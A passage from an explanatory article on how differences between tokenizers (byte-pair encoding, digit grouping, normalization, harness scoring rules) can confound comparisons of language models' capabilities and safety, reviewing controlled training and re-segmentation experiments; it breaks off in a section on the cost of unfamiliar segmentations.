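# Tokenizer differences as a confound when comparing the capabilities and safety of language models

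## What a tokenizer does and how models' tokenizers differ

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into pieces, called tokens, before a language model reads it. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a group of digits or a single byte (computers store a plain English letter as one byte and most other characters as two to four). The model handles each token as one unit. It reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next, and the tokenizer turns the predicted tokens back into text. Developers build their own tokenizers or use someone else's, so two models can receive the same sentence split into different tokens, and into a different number of them.

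A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. It gives every model the same characters, but the way each tokenizer splits the questions and answers may account for some of the gap in scores that readers naturally attribute to the models' ability or safety training. When it does, tokenization is a confound, meaning a factor that varies along with the thing being compared and also affects the score. How much of the gap it explains depends heavily on the test, and sometimes it explains very little.

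Every tokenizer has a vocabulary, a fixed list of the tokens it may use. Each entry has a number, which the model uses to look up a vector (a list of values learned in training) that represents the token. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a study of fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, gives the example of "dogs". If the vocabulary has an entry for "dogs", one vector represents both the animal and the plural. If it doesn't, the model gets "dog" and "s" and has to combine them.

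### Building a vocabulary by byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers are based on byte-pair encoding (BPE). Philip Gage published BPE in 1994 as a way to compress data, and Rico Sennrich and colleagues brought it into machine translation in 2016. BPE starts from single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a training text. An invented training text of fifteen words, for example, might contain "can" six times, "pan" four times, "cans" three times and "pat" twice.

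| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | The four words after the merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + n | 13 | c·an, p·an, c·an·s, p·a·t |
| 2 | c + an | 9 | can, p·an, can·s, p·a·t |
| 3 | p + an | 4 | can, pan, can·s, p·a·t |
| 4 | can + s | 3 | can, pan, cans, p·a·t |

If the developer stops here, the vocabulary has ten entries: the six letters, plus "an", "can", "pan" and "cans". The tokenizer splits new text into letters, then applies the merges in the order it learned them. "Cans" becomes one token and "pans" becomes two, "pan" and "s", because the corpus contained "cans" but not "pans", not because of anything in English. "Snap" stays as four letters because training never merged any of its neighbouring pairs. A developer who stopped after two merges would have a smaller vocabulary and longer sequences.

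The ten entries allow four ways of writing "cans": as one token, as "can" and "s", as "c", "an" and "s", or letter by letter. Each of these is a segmentation of the string. The tokenizer always produces the one-token version, so that is the canonical segmentation and the only one that normally appears in training. All four decode to the same text, so an experimenter can give a model a familiar string in a segmentation it would not normally receive.

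The other schemes differ mainly in how they choose vocabulary entries. WordPiece also merges pairs, but it picks the merge that most raises the likelihood of the training text. Unigram starts with a huge set of candidate pieces and deletes those whose removal least reduces that likelihood under a simple frequency model. A purely byte-level scheme, such as that of Google's ByT5, learns no vocabulary and feeds the model raw bytes. Byte-level BPE is the usual compromise. It runs BPE with the 256 possible bytes as its starting alphabet, so it can segment any string, though sometimes into many tokens.

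### Rules that come before any learning

Before BPE counts pairs, a step called pre-tokenization splits the text into chunks by a fixed rule, and BPE cannot merge across their boundaries. Most rules split at spaces, so "New York" can never become one token, however often it occurs. A newer method, SuperBPE, lifts that restriction in a second round of training. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports that a tokenizer trained this way used 6% fewer tokens on English than OpenAI's tokenizer with a vocabulary of the same size. Rules also differ on contractions, with GPT-2's splitting "we'll" into "we" and "'ll" and GPT-4o's leaving the suffix attached.

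The rules differ most in how they split numbers. GPT-4o's rule takes digits in runs of one to three, while GPT-2's has no such limit, as *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes, so BPE splits long numbers by frequency. Alibaba's Qwen team split numbers into single digits, according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). The number 1234567 can become seven single digits, or it can be split into groups of three from the left, as 123|456|7, or from the right, as 1|234|567, which is how people write thousands. This choice, called digit grouping, can change a model's scores on arithmetic.

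A pre-tokenization rule only sets an upper limit on the size of a token, so finding out how a tokenizer splits text requires running it. Altıntaş and colleagues describe a rule that splits "username12345" into "username", "123" and "45". If the vocabulary lacks "123", the final tokens are "username", "1", "23" and "45". In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained two Unigram tokenizers under rules that allowed three-digit tokens, one grouping digits from the left and the other from the right. Neither learned any token with more than one digit, and both split every test string the same way.

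Some tokenizers also normalize Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Unicode can encode "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by a combining accent, so without normalization, two strings that look the same can produce different tokens. NFC normalization joins such pairs, and NFD separates them. NFKC joins them and also replaces variants of characters with their ordinary forms, which loses information such as whether a 2 was a superscript.

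### The tokenizers of current model families

The simplest way to compare two tokenizers is by tokens per byte, the number of tokens a tokenizer produces for a text divided by the text's length in bytes. The last two columns below are based on token counts from *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) for the same translated sentences, in English and in 204 languages together. Because the tokenizers encode the same text, the ratio of their token counts is also the ratio of their tokens per byte. The digit and normalization entries come mostly from Altıntaş and colleagues, and those for Llama 4 and DeepSeek come from *TokDrift* (2025). Some of the vocabulary sizes come from *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026). Dashes mark cells without a comparable figure.

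| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Digits | Unicode normalization | Tokens per byte, English (GPT-4o = 1) | Tokens per byte, 204 languages (GPT-4o = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o200k_base (GPT-4o and later) | 200,019 | up to three, from the left | none | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Meta Llama 3 | 128,256 | up to three, from the left | none | 1.01 | 1.43 |
| Meta Llama 4 | 200,000 | up to three | – | – | – |
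| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 128,000 | up to three | – | – | – |
| Alibaba Qwen 3 | 151,643 plus control tokens | single | NFC | 1.03 (Qwen 2.5) | 1.33 (Qwen 2.5) |
| Alibaba Qwen 3.6 | 248,044 | – | – | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| Mistral NeMo | 131,072 | single | none | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Google Gemma 3 | 262,144 | single (Gemma 2) | none (Gemma 2) | – | – |

These tokenizers use almost the same number of tokens on an English test and differ mainly in where they split the text, especially inside numbers. Their token counts differ more in other languages. GPT-4's older tokenizer needs only 1% more tokens than GPT-4o's on English but 60% more on the full set. *Tokka-Bench* (Gubler, 2026) found the same pattern, with a gain over GPT-2's tokenizer of less than a tenth on English and five and a half times on Hindi. Efficiency on programming languages has largely converged, as it has on English. Vocabulary size alone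 is a poor predictor of efficiency across languages. Kimi K2, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, has about 164,000 entries and averages 3.19 bytes per token across languages, against 4.25 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, because Moonshot gave so much of the vocabulary to Chinese. Gubler advises comparing tokenizers only within one language, since scripts differ in how many bytes a character takes.

Published vocabulary sizes for the same model often differ by a few dozen or a few hundred entries. Qwen 2.5, for example, has 151,643 ordinary tokens and 22 control tokens (markers for things like the start of a message), and its configuration file pads the total to 151,936. Control tokens and padding don't affect how ordinary text is split, so a small mismatch between two sources doesn't mean the tokenizers differ.

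OpenAI publishes its tokenizers in a free library, *tiktoken*, and Arimbur and colleagues identify o200k_base as the one its current models use. Meta, Google (for Gemma), Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot release tokenizer files with their open models. Many of those files are copies. *Qtok* (Chelombitko, Safronov and Komissarov, 2024) counted only 13 distinct tokenizers among 58 open models. More recently, Hugging Face's small model SmolLM3 reused Llama 3.2's tokenizer, so a comparison between those two models is not confounded by tokenizer differences. Anthropic keeps Claude's tokenizer private. Its *Token counting* documentation describes an interface that accepts a message and returns only the number of tokens in it. For the same prompt, that number rose by roughly 30% with the tokenizer introduced in Claude Opus 4.7.

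### Where the tokenizer enters an evaluation

A tokenizer can change a model's test score by affecting what the model learns in training, how it reads the prompt and writes its answer, and how the test software scores and limits that answer.

The vocabulary determines which strings get their own vector in training. Meister cites an experiment by Pietro Lesci and colleagues in which adding a piece of text to the vocabulary raised the probability a model gave that text by up to 17 times, compared with writing it as two tokens. The tokenizer also affects how much text a model is trained on. Altıntaş and colleagues trained every model on about 100 billion tokens, which came to roughly 100 gigabytes of text for the byte-level tokenizer and 471 for Gemma 2's. They chose equal tokens over equal text because equal text would have meant different numbers of training steps. Either the amount of text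 or the number of steps therefore has to vary along with the tokenizer.

During the test, the canonical segmentation determines which tokens the model receives. A model that receives "cans" as one token has no separate token for each letter. Generating each output token takes one forward pass, a single run of the network, so the answer 1234567 takes seven passes if each digit is a token and three if digits are grouped in threes.

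The third route is the harness, the software that administers the test. On multiple-choice questions, the widely used lm-evaluation-harness appends each answer option to the prompt, computes the log-likelihood the model assigns to it, and picks the option with the highest value. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) applied this procedure to untrained models that assign every token the same probability. With such a model, the procedure always picks the option with the fewest tokens, so the choice reflects the tokenizer and the scoring rule rather than any knowledge in the model. Harnesses also cap the length of answers, usually in tokens, so the same cap can allow different amounts of text for different models.

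### Inspecting a tokenizer before a comparison

An evaluator can learn a lot about a tokenizer without running a model by using intrinsic measures, which need only the tokenizer and some text. TokEval, Meister's open-source library, includes a few dozen of these measures. The most familiar are compression rate (bytes per token by default) and fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Exact match is the share of texts that are unchanged after encoding and decoding.

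TokEval's digit-boundary score measures how well a tokenizer splits numbers. It treats the cuts made by grouping digits in threes from the right as ideal and computes F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the tokenizer's cuts that are ideal) and recall (the share of ideal cuts that the tokenizer makes). In 1234567, the ideal cuts fall after the first and fourth digits. A tokenizer that groups from the left cuts after the third and sixth digits, so it scores 0. One that splits every digit makes six cuts, two of them ideal, so its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.5. In a six-digit number, grouping from the left and from the right gives the same cuts and both score 1, so an evaluator should compute the score on numbers of the same lengths as those in the test.

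Meister also tested whether such measures predict how models perform, by training 1.27-billion-parameter models under 46 tokenizer configurations. Across the main panel of 29 tokenizers, a measure of how evenly a tokenizer uses its vocabulary correlated at −0.80 with bits per byte, a score for text prediction where lower is better. Task scores were much harder to predict. Of 14 measures, only the alignment of tokens with grammatical units of code significantly predicted scores on the programming benchmark MBPP, and Meister attributes even that to the handling of line breaks. With only 29 tokenizers, the analysis could easily have missed moderate effects. But when Meister used the measures to predict how Llama 3's tokenizer would rank among 39 others on text prediction, the predicted rank was first and the trained model came 21st. Evaluators can use intrinsic measures to find a defective tokenizer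 or choose test items to examine more closely, but not to correct a model's score.

Three of Meister's own tokenizers lacked 32 of the 256 byte values because their English training text had never contained them. Encoding silently deleted the missing characters, including the carriage return that ends lines in some code files, so the models never had to predict them. One configuration scored 0.371 bits per byte on code with this defect and a worse 0.399 after Meister retrained it with all 256 bytes. TokEval's sixteen automatic checks include one for this defect.

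Inspecting a published tokenizer takes perhaps an hour. The evaluator first records which files the comparison uses. Arimbur and colleagues fixed the revision of some tokenizers and logged the download date and a cryptographic hash for others. The evaluator then encodes the benchmark's own prompts, answer options and reference answers, because a general text sample may not show how the tokenizer handles the strings that matter. The evaluator should calculate tokens per byte separately for prompts and answers. It also helps to print the tokens for a few dozen items, including some with long numbers, accented words and code, and to confirm that decoding returns the original text.

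Evaluators can see only token counts for Claude. Anthropic recommends sending the same request under two model names and comparing the totals, which is enough to measure a change in length. Meister used two kinds of probe to reconstruct the tokenizer's chunking rules. The first repeated a string many times. If the count grew more slowly than the number of copies, the copies were merging inside one chunk. The second compared the count for two joined strings with the sum of their separate counts. If the joined count was lower, the strings shared a chunk. Meister accepted a rule only when both probes agreed and the result held across several Claude models. The reconstructed rules resemble GPT-4o's, except in their treatment of whitespace, punctuation and apostrophes, but they are an approximation, and the vocabulary itself remains unknown.

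## Deciding what the comparison is meant to show

Whether two models with different tokenizers can be compared fairly depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude from the scores, and official guidance puts that decision first. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) for third-party evaluators. Under this guidance, evaluators state the purpose of a test before choosing benchmarks or running anything. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, outlines draft guidance that follows the same order.

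### Four claims that one result might support

Suppose model A scores ten points higher than model B on a set of arithmetic problems. The simplest conclusion is that A, as sold, does this task better than B. A company choosing a model to check its invoices needs to know this. Customers can't change the tokenizer that comes with a model, so its effects belong in the score. The test should resemble actual use. If the company will give the model a calculator, the evaluator should too.

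A researcher might conclude instead that A is stronger in an underlying ability, such as numerical reasoning. That claim applies beyond this test, because a model that reasons better about numbers should also do better with longer numbers, or with the same numbers written differently. If A leads only because its tokenizer happens to split this test's numbers conveniently, the lead could disappear on another test. To support the broader claim, the researcher needs to control for the tokenizer, at least in part.

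Someone who builds models may care more about whether A's training method is better, and the answer depends on whether the tokenizer counts as part of that method. A team that designed a tokenizer and a training recipe together wants to know their combined effect, while one that plans to copy A's training data but keep its own tokenizer needs the effect of the data alone.

The last claim is that A is below a danger level, meaning nobody could get it to do some hazardous task well enough to matter. B is at most a reference point for this claim. The tokenizer is part of the system under test, but a failure it causes is reassuring only if users can't get around it. If A fails on a long string of digits but succeeds once the user puts spaces between the digits, the evaluator should count A as able to do the task.

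### Confound, mediator and measurement artefact

The same difference between tokenizers can play three roles in a comparison. In these diagrams an arrow means "affects".

- Confound: developer's choices → tokenizer → score, and also developer's choices → training data and model size → score.
- Mediator: training method → tokenizer → what the model learns → score.
- Measurement artefact: tokenizer → number of tokens → scoring rule or limit → score.

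Developers choose a tokenizer, training data and model size together, so a newer model often differs from an older one in all three. This confounds any attempt to credit model A's lead to its data, because the tokenizer may have produced some of that lead. More test questions won't separate the two effects. To do that, someone has to vary the tokenizer while holding the rest as steady as possible, as Altıntaş and colleagues did with their fourteen models.

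The same problem arises even within one model. In the vocabulary experiment described earlier, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, 2025) could not simply compare words that have their own token with words that don't, because tokenizers give tokens to frequent strings, which differ from rare ones in other ways too.

The tokenizer is a mediator when the thing under study affects results partly through the tokenizer. Suppose a new training method adds ten points through better data but loses six through a tokenizer that splits numbers awkwardly, for a net gain of four. An evaluator who holds the tokenizer fixed will report a gain of ten, which is correct for the data but overstates the effect of the whole method.

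Epidemiologists call this error overadjustment. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated study of education and breast cancer in which women with more education had a risk two percentage points higher. Education also made women less likely to smoke, and smoking raised the risk. Adjusting for smoking increased the difference to 13 points, because it removed a path by which education lowers risk. Overadjustment can inflate or reverse an effect, although researchers often assume that it only shrinks one.

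Meister's *Tokenizer ablations* (2026), the documentation for 220 models built to study tokenizers, treats a tokenizer's consequences the same way. Within each training set-up, Meister gave every model the same documents in the same order, but the models still differed in how many tokens they processed and how much text fitted into their context window (the stretch of tokens a model can use at once). Meister calls this "the effect under study, not a confound to remove". An evaluator who equalized the token counts would be answering a different question.

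A measurement artefact affects scores without reflecting the model's abilities. The clearest example is the untrained models described earlier, which "choose" whichever answer has the fewest tokens. The remedy is to change the scoring rule, whichever of the four claims the comparison is meant to support. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly holds that the scoring of outputs should always be comparable, while the right degree of standardization for prompts and settings depends on the goal. A token limit is harder to classify. It may create an artefact if the evaluator imposed it to save money. If the product has the same limit, or the customer pays by the token, it is a real condition of use and belongs in a comparison of models as sold.

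### The argument for controlling

The case for controlling applies to claims about an underlying ability, and it has four premises:

1. People define the ability without reference to tokens.
2. A test score depends on that ability and on whatever else the test demands.
3. The way a tokenizer splits text can make a test easier or harder for a model.
4. The models under comparison split the text of this test differently.

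If all four hold, the tokenizers may account for some of the gap in scores, so the gap alone doesn't establish which model has more of the ability.

The first two premises are ordinary measurement theory. Test designers use the term construct validity for how far a score is evidence about what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and recommended measuring "the phenomenon and only the phenomenon". About a fifth of the benchmarks required a particular output format, such as JSON, which can itself be hard for a model to produce. The paper suggests testing such side skills separately. For arithmetic, an evaluator could check whether each model can copy the digits of a long number before asking it to add two long numbers.

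Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) provide evidence for the third premise in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*. They trained small networks to add three-digit numbers and varied separately how the networks read the numbers and how they wrote the answer. In training, a network receives a correction for each token it predicts. A network that writes single digits therefore gets a correction for each digit, while one that writes 578 as a single token has to work out all three digits in one forward pass, and an error doesn't show which digit was wrong. Networks that read and wrote single digits learned quickly and reached perfect accuracy from every random starting point. Those that read and wrote whole numbers did not learn reliably, and even their five best versions averaged only 85% accuracy.

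Baeumel and colleagues attribute the difference to how the networks wrote answers, since those that wrote them in the same way had similar learning curves. But among the best versions, networks that read single digits and wrote whole numbers reached 99% accuracy, about the same as those that read whole numbers and wrote single digits, so how a network reads numbers probably matters too. Either way, the same sums became easier or harder to learn when only the tokens changed.

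How far this carries over to commercial models is uncertain. Baeumel and colleagues say they cannot estimate the effect's size in practice and that it may be very small in some comparisons. Their experiment also leaves out reinforcement learning and written reasoning, both of which change what a model must work out in a single pass. Lesci and colleagues proved that a perfect model would give a string the same probability under any tokenizer. In their real models, the advantage of having a single token for a string was smaller in larger models, at about 2.7 times for 850 million parameters, but grew during training.

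The fourth premise fails more often than one might expect. Many researchers regard the choice among standard tokenizers as unimportant because studies have found only small differences in performance. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues, 2026) disputes that conclusion but cites a plausible reason for the small differences, which is that over 90% of common words are single tokens in all the tokenizers compared. Two models may therefore receive nearly the same tokens on a test in everyday English, leaving little tokenizer difference to control for. The premise is likely to hold for numbers, code, rare words and other languages. Baeumel and colleagues recommend reporting how each model splits the text that matters for the task, which few papers on numerical reasoning do.

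### Is the tokenizer part of the model?

Alqahtani and colleagues argue that a tokenizer is a core modelling decision rather than a preprocessing step. This view poses a problem for evaluators who want to control for the tokenizer. Training fits a model's weights to one tokenizer, and no customer runs them with another, so the tokenizer is as much a part of the model as the weights are. An evaluator who removes its effect describes a system that nobody uses.

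The experiment with small networks strengthens this objection. Baeumel and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers that predict a quantity from a network's internal activity, to find out which digits of the answer a network had computed before it began to write. In networks that wrote one digit at a time, the probes could reliably read only the next digit, while in networks that wrote whole numbers at once, all three digits became readable by the last layer. The two kinds of network had learned to add in different ways, so they may not share an ability to add that a corrected score could reveal.

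There is no neutral way to make the correction either. Schaeffer and Koyejo proved this for scores based on how well a model predicts text. One can ask which combination of model and tokenizer encodes a text in fewer bits, or how far each model has moved from the starting point its tokenizer gave it. The answers can rank the same models differently, and no single score answers both questions. The bit count suits a comparison of complete systems, while the distance from the starting point is closer to what one needs to support a claim about training.

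A part of a system need not be part of every ability the system has. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the example of a student who knows the material but fails an exam because of anxiety. The anxiety is part of the student but isn't a gap in their knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, its capacity to do the task under ideal conditions. Anything that lowers performance without being part of the competence is an auxiliary factor.

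One of their cases resembles the tokenization problem. Researchers had found that language models could solve letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Others repeated the test with a scrambled alphabet, saw scores drop, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. The original team answered that the scrambled version requires counting letter positions, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. Low scores caused by poor counting are weak evidence about whether a model can reason by analogy.

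This reply works only if the model has the ability and the tokenizer hides it. An evaluator can test this by keeping the weights fixed and putting spaces between the digits, segmenting the same string differently, or giving the model more room to reason before it answers. If the model then adds correctly, the tokenizer was masking an ability. If it still fails after a serious attempt to help it, the tokenizer may have kept it from learning to add, but that is no reason to raise its score. Almost any model can add with enough help, so the evaluator should decide in advance which kinds of help count as "ideal conditions" and offer them to both models.

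The objection therefore holds for models as sold, for training methods that include a tokenizer, and for underlying abilities where the tokenizer has shaped what the model learned. The reply holds where the tokenizer only hides what the model learned, and where a team wants to separate the effect of the training data from that of the tokenizer. A danger assessment should take both into account by testing the real system with its real tokenizer and looking hard for abilities that the usual way of asking doesn't bring out.

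### The tokenizer among other sources of error

Tokenizers are one of many reasons two scores may not be comparable, and often not the biggest. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, has measured the effects of several others or collected existing measurements. In the table below, a scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and runs it as an agent. The figures for repeated runs come from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, who collected 60,000 attempts at the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The tokenizer figure comes from Schaeffer and Koyejo and covers a set of Meister's models, with 85 different tokenizers, on four benchmarks of grammar, mathematics and code.

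| What differs | Test | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature (randomness of output) | gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a science test | scores from 74% to 80%, not statistically significant |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | up to 11% for GPT-5, up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Programming interface | tau-bench, a customer-service test | 23 points, as reported by the developer MiniMax |
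| Nothing: one run compared with another | SWE-bench Verified | 2.2 to 6.0 points |
| Tokenizer, with the same documents and design | four benchmarks, small models | spread of 1.2 to 2.4 times the run-to-run noise |

The tokenizer's effect on those four benchmarks is only a little larger than chance variation. But the models had roughly a billion parameters, and the effect could be larger on a test full of long numbers than on a general one. Chance variation is also larger than many readers assume. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so a score of 77% has a standard error of about three points, and the whole range in the first row could be due to chance. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

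For open models, which many companies host, Epoch AI found that the choice of host was the largest source of variation. Some hosts returned empty or truncated answers, and others allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. When Epoch AI reached Amazon's service through an intermediary, the service didn't receive the reasoning effort setting, so gpt-oss performed the same at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator who saw only the scores could easily mistake such a fault for a weakness of the model.

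Most of these problems are easier to fix than a difference in tokenizers. An evaluator can change hosts, use one scaffold for every model and repeat the runs. Epoch AI says a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code for testing what the best systems can do. Repeating the runs averages out luck but does not remove the tokenizer's effect, because each model splits the same question the same way every time. It makes sense to deal with hosts, scaffolds and noise first, and to investigate the tokenizers if a gap remains and the models split the test's text differently.

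## Isolating the tokenizer's effect by experiment

Researchers have studied the tokenizer's effect in four ways, listed here from roughly the strongest evidence to the weakest: training models that differ only in their tokenizers, giving one trained model the same text in a different segmentation, replacing a trained model's tokenizer, and looking for correlations across existing models. Only the developer can retrain a commercial model with a new tokenizer, so in practice an evaluator who suspects that tokenizers explain part of a gap between two models combines published experiments on small models with re-segmentation tests on the models being compared.

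### Training models that differ only in the tokenizer

TokSuite is the cleanest experiment on tokenizers already in use. Altıntaş and colleagues trained a model of about a billion parameters with each of fourteen published tokenizers, including those of GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2. All the models had the same architecture and were trained for 100,000 steps on documents in the same order. A network's random starting values also affect what it learns, so the team merged the fourteen vocabularies into one "super vocabulary" and generated a single starting vector for each entry. Every model with "dogs" in its vocabulary therefore began with the same vector for it.

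The accompanying test starts from short, easy questions in five languages, such as what the capital of France is, with smaller sets on arithmetic and science. Native speakers altered the questions as real users might, with typos, wrong accents, foreign keyboards or decorative characters, which produced about 5,000 items. The score is the relative drop in accuracy, so a model that falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.20.

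Average drops ranged from 0.17 to 0.27. TokenMonster, an unusual tokenizer with 32,000 entries learned from English alone, had the smallest drop, and Mistral's Tekken had the largest. The other twelve fell between 0.22 and 0.26. To measure the effect of chance, Altıntaş and colleagues trained the model with Llama's tokenizer from three different sets of starting values and got drops of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27. That range is more than half the spread among the tokenizers other than TokenMonster. TokenMonster's lead is larger than that range, but its model also had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered questions, 76% against an average of 84%, so it had less accuracy to lose.

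Single categories can show much clearer effects. Decorative Unicode characters, such as letters inside circles, caused drops of 0.51 to 0.61 for thirteen of the tokenizers but only 0.11 for XGLM's. This difference is far too large to be due to chance, and the mechanism is known. XGLM's tokenizer applies NFKC normalization, which turns the decorated letters into ordinary ones before the model receives them.

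The full suite's models trained on equal numbers of tokens, and therefore on very unequal amounts of text, so Altıntaş and colleagues also trained four models on identical text as a check. The four models' average drop was 0.24, the same as for the full suite, and the researchers conclude that the amount of text does not explain robustness. However, the order of the four changed. Comma, a tokenizer with 64,000 entries, had the smallest drop with equal tokens (0.22, against 0.26 for the other three) but not with equal text (0.24, in a range from 0.23 to 0.25). On the unaltered questions, the model with Qwen 3's tokenizer had the highest accuracy of the four with equal tokens (88%) but tied for the lowest with equal text (81%). Each language has only 40 unaltered questions, so these differences may be due to chance, but they are a good reason not to use the suite to rank tokenizers with similar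 scores.

Model size made little difference. With Llama's tokenizer, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters had drops of 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22, while their accuracy on unaltered questions rose from 78% to 93%. Altıntaş and colleagues infer that tokenizer design is the dominant influence on this kind of robustness, but their results for released models cast some doubt on this. The tokenizers of Qwen 3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2 all gave a drop of 0.26 in the controlled suite, yet the released Qwen3-8B had a drop of 0.11, Gemma 2 9B 0.13 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.19. Since the drops were the same when only the tokenizer varied, the differences between the released models probably come mainly from their training.

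Training models from scratch captures a tokenizer's full effect, including its effect on what the model learns, which no test on a finished model can capture. TokSuite has other limits. Its models are base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They choose among given answers instead of writing their own, and the questions are easy by design. The team left out code and harder mathematics because models of this size performed too erratically on them. Published tokenizers also differ in several ways at once, so the suite can show that one tokenizer did better than another but not which feature was responsible.

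Even the models' sizes differ, because every vocabulary entry needs its own vectors. Lopardo, Salim and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* that the fourteen models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters. They re-tested the suite on a much wider set of benchmarks. The best and worst models differed by 4.5 percentage points on average across the five languages. The largest gap on any of the dozens of benchmarks was 46 points, on a test of analogies, and is a poor guide to the typical gap. Larger vocabularies tended to go with higher scores, but the link was statistically significant only in Italian, and three tokenizers with about 250,000 entries each ranked quite differently.

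To find out which feature matters, researchers build tokenizers that differ in one choice. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* reports 25 such pairs. The largest change came from learning the vocabulary from English text alone, which worsened text prediction across 31 languages by 0.024 to 0.039 bits per byte, depending on the pre-tokenization rule. Each pair trained on equal numbers of tokens, so the models with English-only vocabularies may have done worse partly because they trained on less text. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) addresses this problem with 39 models. At equal token budgets, the models whose tokenizer compressed text better trained on 20 to 48% more text, depending on the language, but they kept some of their advantage when compared at equal amounts of text.

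Controlled experiments on ordinary English find much smaller effects. Lotz, Lopes and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text Compression*, trained models with six published tokenizers on the same English-centric web text, at 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The larger models' average scores on four reasoning benchmarks ranged only from 54.7% to 56.3%, and the ranking of tokenizers at the small size did not reliably predict the ranking at the large one. In translation, however, the rankings at the two sizes largely agreed, and a 350-million-parameter model with a multilingual tokenizer made fewer errors than a 2.7-billion-parameter model with GPT-2's. *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the English result to 8 billion parameters, with similar average scores for two models that differ only in their tokenizers. An average can still hide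 a large effect on numbers or spelling, but these experiments give little reason to suspect the tokenizer when two models differ by ten points on a general English test.

### Re-segmenting text for one model

Re-segmentation needs no training. The experimenter keeps the weights and the text the same and changes only how the text is split into tokens, so any change in score beyond random variation comes from the segmentation. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this with three instruction-tuned models, which are models trained further on examples of instructions and good responses. They ran 20 benchmarks with the canonical segmentation, with a random finer one, and with one token per character.

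| Model | Score kept, random segmentation | Score kept, single characters | GSM8K (school mathematics), canonical and random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3% and 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0% and 70.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9% and 50.8% |

The models had almost certainly never trained on text split this way, so the scores in the first two rows are surprisingly high. Scores generally fell as the pieces got smaller. All three models kept more of their score when they wrote a short answer than when they had to name an option straight away. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the models write in canonical tokens whatever they receive, so after a few words of an answer they have familiar text to build on.

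The unfamiliar segmentation improved performance on some tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four tasks they designed, in which the usual tokens might hinder the model.

| Task | Segmentation tried | Canonical score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting a letter in a string | single characters | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Writing words to fit an acronym | single characters | 49.7 | 57.4 |
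| Choosing the right description of some code | single characters | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | groups of three from the right | 36.5 | 70.2 |

The arithmetic result is the most informative because the two segmentations are equally long. Llama's tokenizer cuts 8492079913 into 849|207|991|3, and the alternative is 8|492|079|913. Both have four tokens, so the alternative gave the model no extra steps in which to process the number. Moving the boundaries still nearly doubled its score, which means that much of its failure on plain numbers did not come from an inability to add. But the team picked these tasks because they expected a gain, and they reported results for only one model, so the table doesn't show how often a tokenizer hides an ability.

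Instruction tuning turned out to be essential for handling text cut into single characters. Base models given such text wrote strings of half-words such as "haviin". To find out which parts of tuning mattered, Zheng and colleagues tuned a small Llama base model and removed parts of the procedure one at a time. They measured the share of output words that appear in a list of 10,000 common English words. The share was 0.79 after ordinary tuning but 0.07 without any template to separate the instruction from the response. Plain "Question" and "Answer" labels worked well enough.

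Their explanation is that models mistake re-segmented words for misspelled ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B could repeat 90.8% of re-segmented words correctly, so it recognized them. But when it had to pick the misspelled word from a pair in which the other word was correct but re-segmented, it scored 48.2% and the tuned version scored 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%. A base model continues seemingly garbled text in the same style, while a tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the question looks. An evaluator should therefore run re-segmentation tests on a tuned model in its normal chat format. Nonsense output from a base model is weak evidence that it lacks the ability being tested.

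#### The cost of unfamiliarity

Re-segmentation changes two things at once. It moves the boundaries between tokens, which may help or hurt, and it gives the model sequences unlike those it trained on, which usually hurts. The score reflects only the net result:

change in score = effect of the new boundaries − cost of unfamiliarity

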